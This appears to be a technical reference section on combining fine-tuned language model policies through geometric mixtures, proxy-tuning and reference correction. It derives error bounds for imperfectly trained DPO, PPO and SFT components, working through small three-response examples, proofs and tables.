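| Weight on objective 2 | Anchor (A, B, C) | Mixed policy (A, B, C) | Ideal policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
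| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.50, 0.13, 0.38 | 0.50, 0.13, 0.38 |
| 1/4 | 0.37, 0.37, 0.26 | 0.44, 0.22, 0.33 | 0.39, 0.20, 0.41 |
| 1/2 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.36, 0.36, 0.27 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.43 |
| 3/4 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.15 | 0.27, 0.53, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.39, 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.11 | 0.17, 0.70, 0.13 | 0.13, 0.50, 0.38 |

Both objectives give C the same score, so moving weight from one to the other should hardly change its probability. That probability stays between 0.38 and 0.43 in the ideal policies but falls from 0.38 to 0.13 in the mixture, because each increase in the second weight also moves the anchor toward a checkpoint that rarely produces C.

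With mismatched KL strengths, the user could always find weights that restored the intended balance between objectives, but here no weights can. For any weight w_2 on the second objective, the mixed policy gives A, B and C probabilities in the proportions 4 : 16^(w_2) : 3, so A is always more likely than C, even if w_2 is negative.

Some users might want a blend of the checkpoints, such as a coding model's skills with a chat model's manner, and penalizing divergence from both checkpoints is a reasonable way to aim for that. But a single number then controls both how much the user cares about an objective and how close the result stays to that objective's checkpoint.

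Experiments on training with several references give conflicting results on whether blending them helps. Le and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Mistral chat models on three small preference datasets, using each model as an extra reference for the other. They measured how often the trained model's implicit reward ranked the preferred response higher. Their method, MRPO, beat ordinary DPO in all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 6.5 percentage points.

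In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) got nearly the opposite result with seven references. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, using references as large as 14 billion. On SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, for six of the seven references, DPO with that reference alone beat every multi-reference method. On UltraFeedback, whose responses are longer, only one multi-reference variant beat the single-reference models, and the original MRPO broke down within five training steps because its gradients stopped being valid numbers. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the preference data supplies nearly all of the useful signal and that the reference mainly keeps the text coherent.

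Neither experiment tests the geometric mean. MRPO uses the harmonic mean, limits how far the extra references can depart from the first one, and recomputes the weights for every preference pair. The negative result comes from one very small model, judged by how it ranks existing responses, but it still weakens the case that blending references is beneficial in itself.

### Dividing out the references

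A user who wants the anchor to be π_0 can remove each component's own reference. Dividing an exact component by its reference leaves only the reward, since π_i(y)/ref_i(y) is proportional to exp(R_i(y)/β). Raising these ratios to the user weights and applying them to π_0 gives the ideal policy:

p*(y) ∝ π_0(y) · Π (π_i(y)/ref_i(y))^(w_i)

In the example, the ratio for component 1 is (4, 1, 3), and the ratio for component 2 is (4, 16, 3) divided by (4, 4, 1), which is (1, 4, 3). With equal weights and a uniform π_0, the result is (2, 2, 3)/7, the original ideal mixture. If every ref_i equals π_0, the references cancel and the formula reduces to the ordinary geometric mixture. If the KL strengths also differ, replacing the exponents w_i with w_iβ_i/β corrects for both mismatches.

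The best-tested use of this formula has just one ratio. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, and Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, both use it to avoid fine-tuning a large model. A developer fine-tunes a small model and adds the resulting change in its logits to the logits of the large one:

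large untuned + (small tuned − small untuned)

In the notation above, the large model is π_0, the small tuned model is π_1, the small untuned model is ref_1, and w_1 = 1. Liu, Han and colleagues call this proxy-tuning.

Their main experiment applied the difference between the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat to the 13- and 70-billion-parameter base models. They compared the results with the official chat models of those sizes on arithmetic, open-ended instructions, toxicity and truthfulness. On average, proxy-tuning closed 91% of the gap between the base and chat models at 13 billion parameters and 88% at 70 billion.

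The averages hide a wide spread. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Base | Proxy-tuned | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate, %) | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems (accuracy, %) | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic responses (%) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Truthful and informative answers (%) | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Proxy-tuning closed only about half of the gap in arithmetic, but it scored higher than the chat model on truthfulness, which raises the average. On programming tests, where the small model came from the Code Llama family, the proxy-tuned models improved on their large base models but beat the small coding model used alone in only one of four cases. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that extra general pretraining adds little once a model has specialized in code.

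Mitchell and colleagues used the formula to study what each stage of training contributes. Across three model families, combining a large base model with a small fine-tuned pair closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large fine-tuned models. Changing the size of the models in the pair mostly affected helpfulness. This suggests that the ratio captures behavior more than knowledge. In a count of the words that proxy-tuning made more likely, the top ten came from phrases like "I cannot provide" and "is a common myth", which also supports this interpretation.

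Dividing by the reference removes the behaviors the checkpoint already had but keeps any that training added. A component that learned to refuse during that training will still add refusals to the mixture.

Shi and colleagues give a version for several objectives. The developer tunes one small model separately for each objective, raises each tuned model's probabilities to the power of the user's weight for that objective, and multiplies the results together. The developer then divides by the small untuned model's probabilities and multiplies by the large model's. All the components share a single small reference. The main experiments in their paper don't test this version, and the proxy-tuning results cannot show whether the user weights keep their meaning because they transfer only one change, at full strength.

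To apply the correction, the user needs every reference and has to run them all alongside the components. With two components from different checkpoints, the user runs four models at each token, or five if π_0 is neither of the references. Using another model in place of ref_i leaves an error of w_i times the log-ratio between the two models.

Developers do not always release the reference checkpoint. Llama 2 Chat, for example, went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, where the KL penalty kept it close to the supervised fine-tuned model. Proxy-tuning instead divides by the original base model's probabilities. The ratio therefore reflects both stages of training, which suits someone who wants a chat model but does not isolate the reward from the second stage.

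The models also need the same vocabulary, because the formula adds and subtracts their scores for each token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes. It used a pair of OLMo 2 models with 1 billion parameters to steer Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and the result consistently beat both the Llama base model and the small tuned model. This is better evidence that the ratio transfers between unrelated models, since the main proxy-tuning experiments used only models from the Llama 2 family.

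Limited access to a model's outputs can also be a problem. Liu, Han and colleagues could see only the five most likely tokens from GPT-3.5, so they tested it on multiple-choice questions about recent news. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%.

A harder problem arises with text that ref_i rarely produces, because the ratio then divides one tiny probability by another, and a small absolute error in either can change it completely. Suppose ref_2 gives C a probability of only 0.001 and splits the rest equally between A and B. The ideal component 2 would produce C about once in 800 responses. If training leaves the ratio at (1, 4, 1) instead of (1, 4, 3), C appears about once in 2,500 responses. Nobody would notice this in ordinary use, and it lowers component 2's own objective by less than 0.001. But if π_0 is uniform, the corrected equal mixture becomes (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), which puts C last and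 lowers the mixture's objective by 0.034.

Errors like this are likely wherever training gave the component little information. PPO trains the component on responses it generates, which at first are samples from ref_i. DPO trains it only on the pairs in its dataset. If π_0 often generates text that neither source covers, the mixture applies the ratio to text far from what the component was trained on.

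Proxy-tuning can still work for text that the untuned models rarely write. Liu, Han and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on arithmetic solutions that all marked the final answer with four hash symbols. The untuned models would hardly ever write this marker, but the small model learned it well because it was in every training example, and more than 99.7% of the proxy-tuned large models' answers used it.

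### Do supervised fine-tuned models fit the formula?

Many available models were trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate example responses, and never went through PPO or DPO. Shi and colleagues include an SFT coding model in their TÜLU mixture. They justify this by assuming that SFT implicitly optimizes some reward under a KL penalty toward the starting checkpoint.

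A reward of this kind always exists, since any model with positive probabilities is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Mitchell and colleagues use this fact to apply their formula to any fine-tuned model, and *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) uses it to treat SFT and DPO models alike, as having learned the reward contained in their data. But a model damaged by training on random text also has an implicit reward, so the existence of such a reward doesn't show that it is the one the developer intended.

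The SFT objective gives reasons to doubt it. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) defines the loss as the average of −log π(y*) over the example responses y*. This loss contains no reference model and no β. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it is lowest when the model matches the distribution of the example responses, whatever checkpoint the developer started from. But the implied reward depends on the checkpoint.

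Suppose the people who write the examples produce A, B and C in the proportions 1 : 1 : 2, and SFT reproduces these proportions. If the starting checkpoint is uniform, the ratio π/π_ref is also 1 : 1 : 2, and the implied reward is highest for C. But if the starting checkpoint already produced C three-quarters of the time, in the proportions 1 : 1 : 6, the ratio is 3 : 3 : 1, and the implied reward is lowest for C. The data and the final model are the same in both cases. Applying the second ratio to a uniform π_0 would give C a probability of 1/7, although the people who wrote the examples chose it half the time.

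For a fully trained SFT model, the correction can do harm because it adjusts for a starting checkpoint that no longer influences the final model. In practice, SFT runs use limited data and stop early, so their models usually retain some of the checkpoint's influence, but users have no formula for how much.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, try to derive the link instead of assuming it. They start from an objective that matches the model to expert demonstrations, with a KL penalty toward the base model, and rewrite it as a search for a reward. The objective reduces to the ordinary SFT loss if they measure the mismatch between model and demonstrations by total variation distance and assume that the starting model is already optimal for the initial reward. They conclude that SFT learns an implicit reward in the same way as DPO.

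Little of the penalty remains in Wang, Cheng and colleagues' derivation, because the reference appears in the final objective only as a constant, which has no effect on the gradient, and β only rescales the loss. They say that nothing in SFT then holds the model near its base. To compensate, they recommend a smaller learning rate, which they report raised one win rate after later DPO training from 15.6% to 21.5%. How far an SFT model moves therefore depends on settings, such as the learning rate, that do not appear in the closed form.

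This makes it hard to give user weights a clear meaning, because comparing the two models gives only the ratio of the reward to β. For a PPO or DPO model, the developer can look up the β used in training. An SFT model has no such β, so the correction w_iβ_i/β cannot be computed. Dividing by the spread of the log-ratios, as suggested earlier for unknown β, would put the components on a common scale, but for SFT that spread partly depends on how long training ran.

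SFT models can still work well in these formulas. The small arithmetic model described above was an SFT model, as was one that Liu, Han and colleagues trained on trivia questions. Proxy-tuning with these two models closed 84% of the gap to directly tuned models at 13 billion parameters and 87% at 70 billion. Two of the three model families that Mitchell and colleagues tested also used only SFT. In these cases the change from fine-tuning was worth transferring, whether or not a KL-regularized reward produced it.

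## What theory says about approximately trained models

If the components share a reference checkpoint and a KL strength but are imperfectly trained, their log errors b_i have no known formula, so theory can only bound the loss they cause. As before, the mixed policy p is proportional to p*(y)·exp(b̄(y)), where b̄ = Σ w_i b_i is the averaged log error, and p scores β·KL(p‖p*) below p* on the user's objective.

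The maximum size of this loss depends on what "nearly optimal" means. The mixture is very close to ideal if every component's log error is small on every response, but it can lose a hundred times as much as its components do if the only requirement is that each loses little on its own objective.

### The published guarantee for MOD

Shi and colleagues prove a guarantee for MOD with imperfect components. It has two conditions:

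1. No log error is larger than L in size, so |b_i(y)| ≤ L for every component, prompt and response.
2. The reference checkpoint is close to every component and every ideal component, so KL(π_ref‖π_i) ≤ C and KL(π_ref‖π_i*) ≤ C. (This constant C has nothing to do with response C in the examples.)

The mixture then loses at most 2·exp(C)·L compared with the ideal policy. This loss is KL(p‖p*), because Shi and colleagues divide the objective by β before they measure it. Multiplying by β converts the loss to units of reward. At β = 0.1, a bound of 0.2 means a loss of at most 0.02 units of reward.

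The proof compares two normalizing constants. Let g(y) be the product of the π_i(y)^(w_i), and let Z_w be its sum over all responses. Let Z_w* be the same sum for the ideal components. Then p = g/Z_w, and averaging log(p/p*) over p gives

KL(p‖p*) = E_p[b̄] + log(Z_w*/Z_w)

Condition 2 bounds the constants Z_w and Z_w* away from zero. Z_w is the average of exp(−Σ w_i log(π_ref/π_i)) over responses sampled from the reference model. By Jensen's inequality, an average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, so Z_w ≥ exp(−C). The same argument gives Z_w* ≥ exp(−C).

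The next term, E_p[b̄], equals g(y)·b̄(y) summed over y and divided by Z_w. Because g(y) is a weighted geometric mean, it never exceeds the arithmetic mean with the same weights, Σ w_i π_i(y) (the AM–GM inequality). Shi and colleagues replace g(y) with this upper bound, which turns the sum into a weighted average of terms E_π_i[b_j], none of which exceeds L. Since 1/Z_w ≤ exp(C), this gives E_p[b̄] ≤ exp(C)·L. A similar argument, averaging over p* instead of p, gives the same limit for log(Z_w*/Z_w), and adding the two limits gives the theorem.

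The AM–GM step has a gap. It replaces g(y) with something larger, which lowers the term g(y)·b̄(y) in the sum wherever b̄(y) is negative, so the inequality can fail.

The proof requires the sum of g·b̄ to be no larger than the same sum with arithmetic means in place of the geometric means g. This fails in a version of the three-response example. Let the ideal components be in the ratios 4 : 1 : 1 and 1 : 4 : 1, and suppose that both trained components give response C three times its ideal weight relative to A and B, so that the ratios become 4 : 1 : 3 and 1 : 4 : 3. With equal mixing weights, b̄ is log(3/4) ≈ −0.29 on A and B and log(9/4) ≈ 0.81 on C. The geometric means are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.375, which give a sum of 0.160. The arithmetic means are 0.3125, 0.3125 and 0.375, which put more weight on A and B, where b̄ is negative, and give a sum of only 0.124.

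The theorem is still true, and the repaired proof is simpler. Since b̄(y) never exceeds L, its average over p is also at most L. Z_w/Z_w* is the average of exp(b̄) over p*, which is at least exp(−L), so log(Z_w*/Z_w) is at most L. The loss is therefore at most 2L, with no factor of exp(C) and no need for condition 2.

Dropping condition 2 matters because training does not enforce it. Shi and colleagues argue that C is small in practice because the KL penalty and early stopping keep models near the reference. But the penalty limits KL(π_i‖π_ref), while the condition concerns KL(π_ref‖π_i). Suppose a component nearly eliminates half of what the reference would write and keeps the rest in the same proportions. Then KL(π_i‖π_ref) is only about log 2, or 0.69, but KL(π_ref‖π_i) can be arbitrarily large. At C = 10, the published bound would be about 22,000 times 2L.

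### A bound that shrinks with the square of the error

The loss also has a much tighter bound. The derivation is this reference's own, although each step is standard.

Since p* is proportional to p·exp(−b̄),

KL(p‖p*) = E_p[b̄] + log E_p[exp(−b̄)]

If b̄ were the same for every response, the two terms would cancel. Hoeffding's lemma limits what is left when b̄ varies. For any random quantity X that stays within an interval of width D, log E[exp(X)] − E[X] is at most D²/8. (By Taylor's theorem, the left side is half the variance of X under some reweighting of its probabilities, and a quantity confined to an interval of width D has a variance of at most D²/4.)

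Take X = −b̄. With non-negative weights that sum to 1, b̄ is a weighted average of numbers between −L and L, so it also lies in [−L, L] and D is at most 2L. Therefore

KL(p‖p*) ≤ (2L)²/8 = L²/2

At L = 0.1, this gives 0.005, while the published bound gives at least 0.2 because exp(C) is at least 1. For L above 4, the simpler bound of 2L is tighter.

In the example above, both components overvalue response C. The largest log error is L = log(9/4), b̄ has a range of D = log 3, and the reference is uniform, which makes C about 0.23.

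| | KL(p‖p*) |
|---|---|
| Published bound, 2·exp(C)·L | 2.04 |
| Repaired bound, 2L | 1.62 |
| L²/2 | 0.33 |
| D²/8 | 0.15 |
| Actual value | 0.13 |

The constant 1/2 cannot be improved for small L. For example, a single model that gives two responses a probability of 50% each, when the ideal is 45.25% and 54.75%, has log errors of at most 0.1 and loses 0.0045.

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound of the same quadratic form for single models. A policy that is exactly optimal for an estimated reward instead of the true one loses at most 1/β times the average squared error in the reward, where the average is over a policy between the estimated and true optima. A mixture is exactly optimal for a reward that is off by β·b̄, so the lemma gives KL(p‖p*) ≤ L², twice the bound from Hoeffding's lemma.

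Earlier analyses bounded the loss by the reward error itself rather than its square, which implies that a developer needs four times as much data to halve the loss. Zhao and colleagues show that twice as much is sufficient once the target loss is small and the data cover the responses well enough.

The tighter bound also gives a useful limit on calibration error. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the probability that a policy gives its own responses and their true probability. Shi and colleagues cite a result that using p instead of p* raises this error by at most 2·√(2·KL(p‖p*)). At L = 0.1, their own bound on the KL divergence gives a limit of at least 1.26, which is useless because calibration error can never exceed 1. The L²/2 bound limits the increase to 0.2.

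If some weights are negative, b̄ can leave the interval [−L, L], and the bound becomes (L·Σ|w_i|)²/2. Weights of 1.5 and −0.5 make the bound four times as large. Shi and colleagues also tried weights of 5 and −4, which make it 81 times as large. For unequal KL strengths, the corrected exponents replace the weights in this formula. The sum leaves out the reference checkpoint's exponent because the user has the exact reference.

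When errors are small, KL(p‖p*) is approximately half the variance of b̄ over the mixture's responses, so correlation between the components' errors affects the loss. Suppose two equally weighted components have log errors with the same variance. Averaging them halves the variance, and therefore the loss, if the errors are uncorrelated, but does not help if the errors are identical. Two components trained on the same flawed data would probably be closer to the identical case.

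### Why L is hard to know

The L²/2 bound is useful only if L, the largest log error on any response to any prompt, is small. Shi and colleagues expect L to be small when the components are close to optimal. But PPO and DPO both improve averages, and the average error can be small even when the largest is very large. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis mainly treats a policy as a table with a separate entry for each response, which ignores the errors a neural network makes when it generalizes.

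*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a KL divergence is the mean of a log-ratio, and the mean is a poor guide to extreme values. Its simplest example has two possible responses, one of them rare, and estimates the rare one's probability as its frequency in n samples. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000 and n is 1,000, there is about a 37% chance that the rare response never appears, which makes the estimate zero and the log error infinite. A neural network never outputs a probability of exactly zero, but it can easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand on a response that was not in its training data.

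Long responses make the problem worse because errors add up across tokens, as small differences in style between checkpoints do. If each token's error is at most 0.01, a 300-token response can have an error of 3, and L²/2 rises to 4.5. This happens when all the errors have the same sign, and a uniform L has to allow for that case. If the token errors instead behave like independent noise of the same size, they mostly cancel, and the loss is about 0.015, 300 times smaller.

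Chen and colleagues show that even the average error can grow with length. They construct a one-parameter family of models and prove that, for any method of estimating the parameter from n examples, there is a data distribution for which the KL divergence is at least T/(4n) with probability at least 1/4, where T is the number of tokens. In their experiments on a graph reasoning task, the divergence after training also grew in proportion to T. But the share of responses whose probability the model badly underestimated did not depend on T, so a large total divergence on long text need not mean that the model gets many responses badly wrong. These results apply to PPO and DPO only by analogy, because they concern models that imitate data, and the KL divergence is averaged over that data instead of over the model's own responses.

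In some settings, a uniform bound is reasonable because an error cannot be confined to unusual responses. Zhao and colleagues assume that for any two candidate reward functions, the squared difference on a single response is at most κ² (D² in their notation) times the average squared difference over the reference's responses. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, κ² can be as small as roughly d. With κ² = 100, if the root-mean-square error on the reference's responses is 0.01, the error on each of them is at most 0.1. But a language model's implicit reward is far more flexible than a sum of 100 features, and it can be accurate on ordinary text and badly wrong elsewhere.

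### A bound based on each component's own loss

Kurennoy and colleagues avoid L altogether. They use the component regret, β·KL(π_i‖π_i*), which is how much a component loses on its own objective. They also use the coverage ratio

c_i = max_y p(y)/π_i(y)

which measures how much more likely the mixture can make any response than component i does. Their Proposition 6 is

KL(p‖p*) ≤ Σ w_i c_i KL(π_i‖π_i*)

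Multiplying both sides by β, the mixture's loss is at most the weighted sum of the component regrets, each multiplied by its coverage ratio.

The proof uses the function h(u) = exp(−u) − 1 + u, which is zero at u = 0, positive everywhere else, and convex. It has four steps:

1. As before, KL(p‖p*) = E_p[b̄] + log E_p[exp(−b̄)]. Since log v ≤ v − 1 for any positive v, this is at most E_p[h(b̄)].
2. Because h is convex, its value at the average b̄ is at most the average of its values, so E_p[h(b̄)] ≤ Σ w_i E_p[h(b_i)].
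3. By the definition of c_i, p(y) ≤ c_i π_i(y) for every response. Since h is never negative, E_p[h(b_i)] ≤ c_i E_π_i[h(b_i)].
4. The average of exp(−b_i) over π_i is the sum of π_i(y)·π_i*(y)/π_i(y), which is 1. The exponential and the −1 in h therefore cancel, leaving E_π_i[b_i], which is KL(π_i‖π_i*).

The inequality in step 2 shows that the mixture depends on each component's accuracy on text the mixture generates, but a component's regret measures its accuracy on text it generates itself. The coverage ratio accounts for this difference when regret is used in the bound.

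In the example where both components overvalue response C, each has a KL error of 0.124. For component 1, the largest coverage ratio comes from response B, which has probability 2/7 in the mixture and 1/8 under the component, so c_1 = 16/7. By symmetry, c_2 is the same. The bound is then 0.28, about twice the actual value of 0.13, which is slightly larger than either component's error.

A coverage ratio is at least 1, and equals 1 only when the mixture and the component are identical. Similar components therefore have ratios near 1, and their mixture loses little more than they do. But ratios can become huge for long responses. If the mixture gives each token of some response 1.05 times the probability that a component does, the ratio exceeds two million after 300 tokens.

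A user also cannot reliably measure c_i. Kurennoy and colleagues point out that it is a maximum over all responses, so the largest ratio in a sample may understate it. The same difficulty arises in the theory of training single models, where Zhao and colleagues discuss conditions that limit the ratio between a new policy and the reference, either for all policies or only for those within a fixed KL distance.

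Proposition 6 also assumes that the user samples from p exactly. Kurennoy and colleagues show that sampling errors and training errors do not simply add up, and that sampling p more accurately can move the output further from p*.

### How two small losses become one large one

Without a limit on the coverage ratio, small component regrets guarantee nothing. Kurennoy and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 7, with a family of examples that depends on a small number η. At η = 0.01, the probabilities are approximately:

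| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1, as supplied | 0.99 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| Component 2, as supplied | 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.834 |
| Ideal component 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Ideal component 2 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.000001 |
| Ideal policy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.000005 |

For example, A could be a detailed answer, B a refusal and C a vague reply that satisfies nobody. Component 1 almost always answers, and component 2 almost always refuses. Each also gives the vague reply 1% of the time, although its ideal version would almost never do so.

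Each component's regret is small because it rarely produces the responses whose probabilities it gets wrong. Its probability for response C is 10,000 times too high, but it produces C only once in 100 times, which adds 0.01·log(10,000)·β, or about 0.092β, to its regret. It also gives the other component's most likely response a probability 10,000 times too low, but this has a negligible effect because it produces that response only once in a million times. The total regret is therefore about 0.09β.

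Each component gives almost no probability to the other's most likely response, so the geometric means for A and B are only about 0.001, compared with 0.01 for C. After rescaling, the mixture produces C 83% of the time, while the ideal policy would produce it about five times in a million. Response C contributes 0.834·log(0.834/0.000005), or about 10.0, to KL(p‖p*), and the mixture's shortfall on A and B subtracts about 0.3. The mixture therefore loses about 9.7β, more than 100 times what either component loses.

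This is consistent with the earlier bounds, but they are too loose to help much. The largest log error is log(10,000), or 9.2, so the 2L bound allows a loss of up to 18β. The coverage ratio is about 83,000 because component 1 gives B a probability of only one in a million. With that ratio, Proposition 6 allows a loss of up to about 7,600β.

A component with a small regret can still produce responses that it greatly overestimates. A bound by Chen and colleagues limits how often this happens. If the component's KL error is k, the probability that it produces a response it overestimates by a factor of N or more is at most k/(log N − 1). With k = 0.092 and N = 10,000, the limit is 1.1%, and the components in the example reach 1%.

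### Why no other rule can avoid the problem

Theorem 7 shows that no rule using only the components, the weights, the reference checkpoint and β can fully solve this problem, even if it is more cautious than multiplying probabilities. A flawed component can be identical to an ideal one for a different reward. If response C really were an acceptable compromise, these same components would be accurate and the mixture would be right to choose it. The rule has the same inputs in both situations, so it must produce the same output.

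Let P be the ideal policy when the components are accurate, and let Q be the ideal policy when they are flawed. P favors response C, and Q almost never produces it. No distribution μ is close to both. To prove this, Kurennoy and colleagues use the fact that the larger of two numbers is at least as large as any weighted average of them:

max(KL(μ‖P), KL(μ‖Q)) ≥ (5/6)·KL(μ‖P) + (1/6)·KL(μ‖Q)

Let A_η be the sum over responses of P(y)^(5/6)·Q(y)^(1/6). The right side equals −log A_η plus another KL divergence, which cannot be negative, so it is at least −log A_η. P gives A and B at most √η each, and Q gives response C at most η^(5/2), so each of the three terms in A_η is at most η^(5/12). Any rule must therefore lose at least

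β·[(5/12)·log(1/η) − log 3]

in one of the two situations. As η shrinks, the component regrets go to zero, but this minimum grows without limit. The theorem also covers rules that choose at random, rules that draw any number of samples from the components, and rules that know an upper limit on the regrets.

At η = 0.01, some rules are much safer than others. The next table gives the loss on the combined objective, in units of β, for several choices. The safest choice, about (0.435, 0.435, 0.13), is the distribution that minimizes the larger of the two losses.

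| Output | Loss if components are accurate | Loss if components are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mixture | 0 | 9.7 |
| Component 1 alone | 2.4 | 0.75 |
| Arithmetic average of components | 1.7 | 0.07 |
| Safest possible choice | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Of these, only the geometric mixture is optimal when the components are accurate, but it is by far the worst when they are not. The arithmetic average does much better in the worst case because it produces response C only as often as the components do. For the same reason, it misses a good compromise when there is one. Someone with a reliable reward score for response C would know which situation they were in.

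For small η, the geometric mixture's own loss grows about six times as fast as the theorem's lower limit:

| η | Regret of each component | Loss of the geometric mixture | Worst-case loss of the safest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 3.3 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 9.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

At realistic values of η, most of the damage comes from the choice of rule. The damage that no rule can avoid becomes large only when η is extremely small.

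### What the counterexample assumes

The loss in the theorem can be unlimited only if the rewards have an unlimited range, as Kurennoy and colleagues note. If the rewards and the components' implicit rewards each vary by at most B across responses, then β·b̄ varies by at most 2B, and the mixture cannot lose more than 2B. A developer can limit the range of an explicit reward model by clipping its scores. Zhao and colleagues point out that DPO has no equivalent safeguard, because its reward exists only implicitly in the policy.

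The example at η = 0.01 is still possible when the range of rewards is limited. With a uniform reference, each ideal component's best and worst responses differ in reward by 13.8β. At β = 0.1, this difference is about 1.4 units, so under the Bradley–Terry model people prefer the better response about 80% of the time. The loss of 9.7β is then nearly 1 unit of reward.

The construction also needs components that give almost no probability to each other's favorite response. Each supplied component makes two mistakes, since it nearly drops the other's favorite and it produces response C too often. Correcting one mistake at a time shows how they interact (losses are again in units of β):

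| Mistakes in each component | Regret of each component | Loss of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly drops the other's favorite | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Produces response C too often | 0.082 | 0.39 |
| Both | 0.092 | 9.7 |

Either mistake alone does limited harm. If each component gives the other's favorite a probability of 1%, the mixture can still produce A and B, response C appears only about 5% of the time, and the coverage ratio falls from 83,000 to 48. When both mistakes are present, C is the only response to which both components give more than a negligible probability.

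Although a minimum probability of 1% is easy to impose on three responses, it is impossible for a language model's complete responses, because there are far too many of them and almost all are extremely unlikely. The closest equivalent is for each component to keep some probability on the kinds of answers that the other components often give. A developer who checks only a component's regret, or reads a few hundred of its outputs, would not notice if it had lost that probability. In the example, component 1 should produce B in about 1% of responses but produces it about once in a million.

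## How far DPO and PPO models are from the ideal policy

No one appears to have published a measurement of the log error b_i for a full-size DPO or PPO model. Researchers have only indirect evidence, from analyzing the two loss functions, training models on a single prompt, comparing small models on a known reward, and testing how well a DPO model's implicit reward predicts new preferences. This evidence suggests that log errors are often large, and that many occur on responses a component rarely produces, where they barely affect its regret.

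A developer who knows the reward could measure these errors directly. Taking logarithms of the closed form for two responses y and y′ gives

b_i(y) − b_i(y′) = G − (R_i(y) − R_i(y′))/β

where G is the log-ratio gap, log(π_i(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π_i(y′)/π_ref(y′)). The constant Z cancels. If y scores one unit more than y′ and β = 0.1, the ideal gap is 10, and a model with a gap of 7 has a relative log error of −3. The hard part is knowing the reward. A PPO developer can check the model against the reward model used in training, but that is itself an estimate of what people prefer, and DPO has no separate reward model at all.

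### What the DPO loss determines

For a pair with preferred response y and rejected response y′, the DPO loss is −log σ(βG), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Suppose a fraction q of people prefer y. With unlimited comparisons, the average loss is lowest when σ(βG) = q. In the Bradley–Terry model this means βG = R(y) − R(y′), so the fully trained model has no relative error on that pair.

The loss does not depend on the probability of any response outside the pair. Comparisons of A with B and of B with C determine all three relative probabilities. But if the data for component 1 in the three-response example compare only A with B, every model with probabilities in the ratio 4 : 1 : c has the same minimal loss, although the ideal policy has c = 3.

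The value of c that training reaches depends on the model. If each response has its own adjustable score, gradient descent raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount, while C's doesn't change. Starting from a uniform checkpoint, this gives A, B and C probabilities in the ratio 4 : 1 : 2. Component 2, trained the same way, ends at 1 : 4 : 2. Their equal mixture gives each response a probability of 1/3, so mixing these two fully trained DPO models reproduces the reference checkpoint.

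In a neural network, responses share parameters, so training on A and B also changes the probability of C, sometimes in the wrong direction. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives an example where one response has a reference probability of 1/2 and n others share the rest equally. The model can represent only a restricted set of rewards, and DPO gives a high reward to a rare response outside the data. With n = 100 and β = 0.1, the paper's formula gives that response a probability of about 60%, up from 0.5%, while the common response falls from 50% to 40%. At β = 1, the rare response reaches only 1%.

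DPO's KL penalty is also weaker than it looks, because it applies only through the preference pairs. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) trained models on comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness and found that DPO significantly lowered their scores on unrelated tests of common sense and mathematics.

### Why β does not fix how far DPO moves

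Azar and colleagues (2023) identified a further problem, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) summarizes. When a prompt has only two responses and every annotator in the dataset prefers y to y′, the loss −log σ(βG) keeps falling as G grows, for any positive β. No finite G minimizes it, so training pushes the probability of y′ toward zero however strong the KL penalty is meant to be.

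This can happen even when people disagree. If 95% of people prefer y, the reward difference is log 19, or about 2.9, and the ideal gap at β = 0.1 is about 29. But ten randomly sampled annotators will all prefer y about 60% of the time, and the gap that minimizes the loss is then infinite. If the dataset has only one label per pair, it is infinite for every pair.

How far the model moves then depends on when training stops. For plain gradient descent with one adjustable score per response, the gap satisfies

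βG + exp(βG) = 1 + 2β²t

where t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The table shows the gap at three stopping times:

| β | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 9.8 | 79 |
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 29 | 53 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 7.6 | 9.9 |

At t = 100, the model with β = 0.01 has moved the least, even though a smaller β should let the model move further. This is because β also multiplies the gradient, so a small β slows training.

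The realized KL strength is the reward difference divided by the observed gap G, which gives the β at which that gap would be ideal. If the true preference is 95%, the model trained at β = 0.1 has a realized strength of 0.37 at the first stopping time, 0.10 at the second and 0.06 at the third. Optimizers that rescale the gradient, such as AdamW, would give different numbers, but the gap would still have no finite limit.

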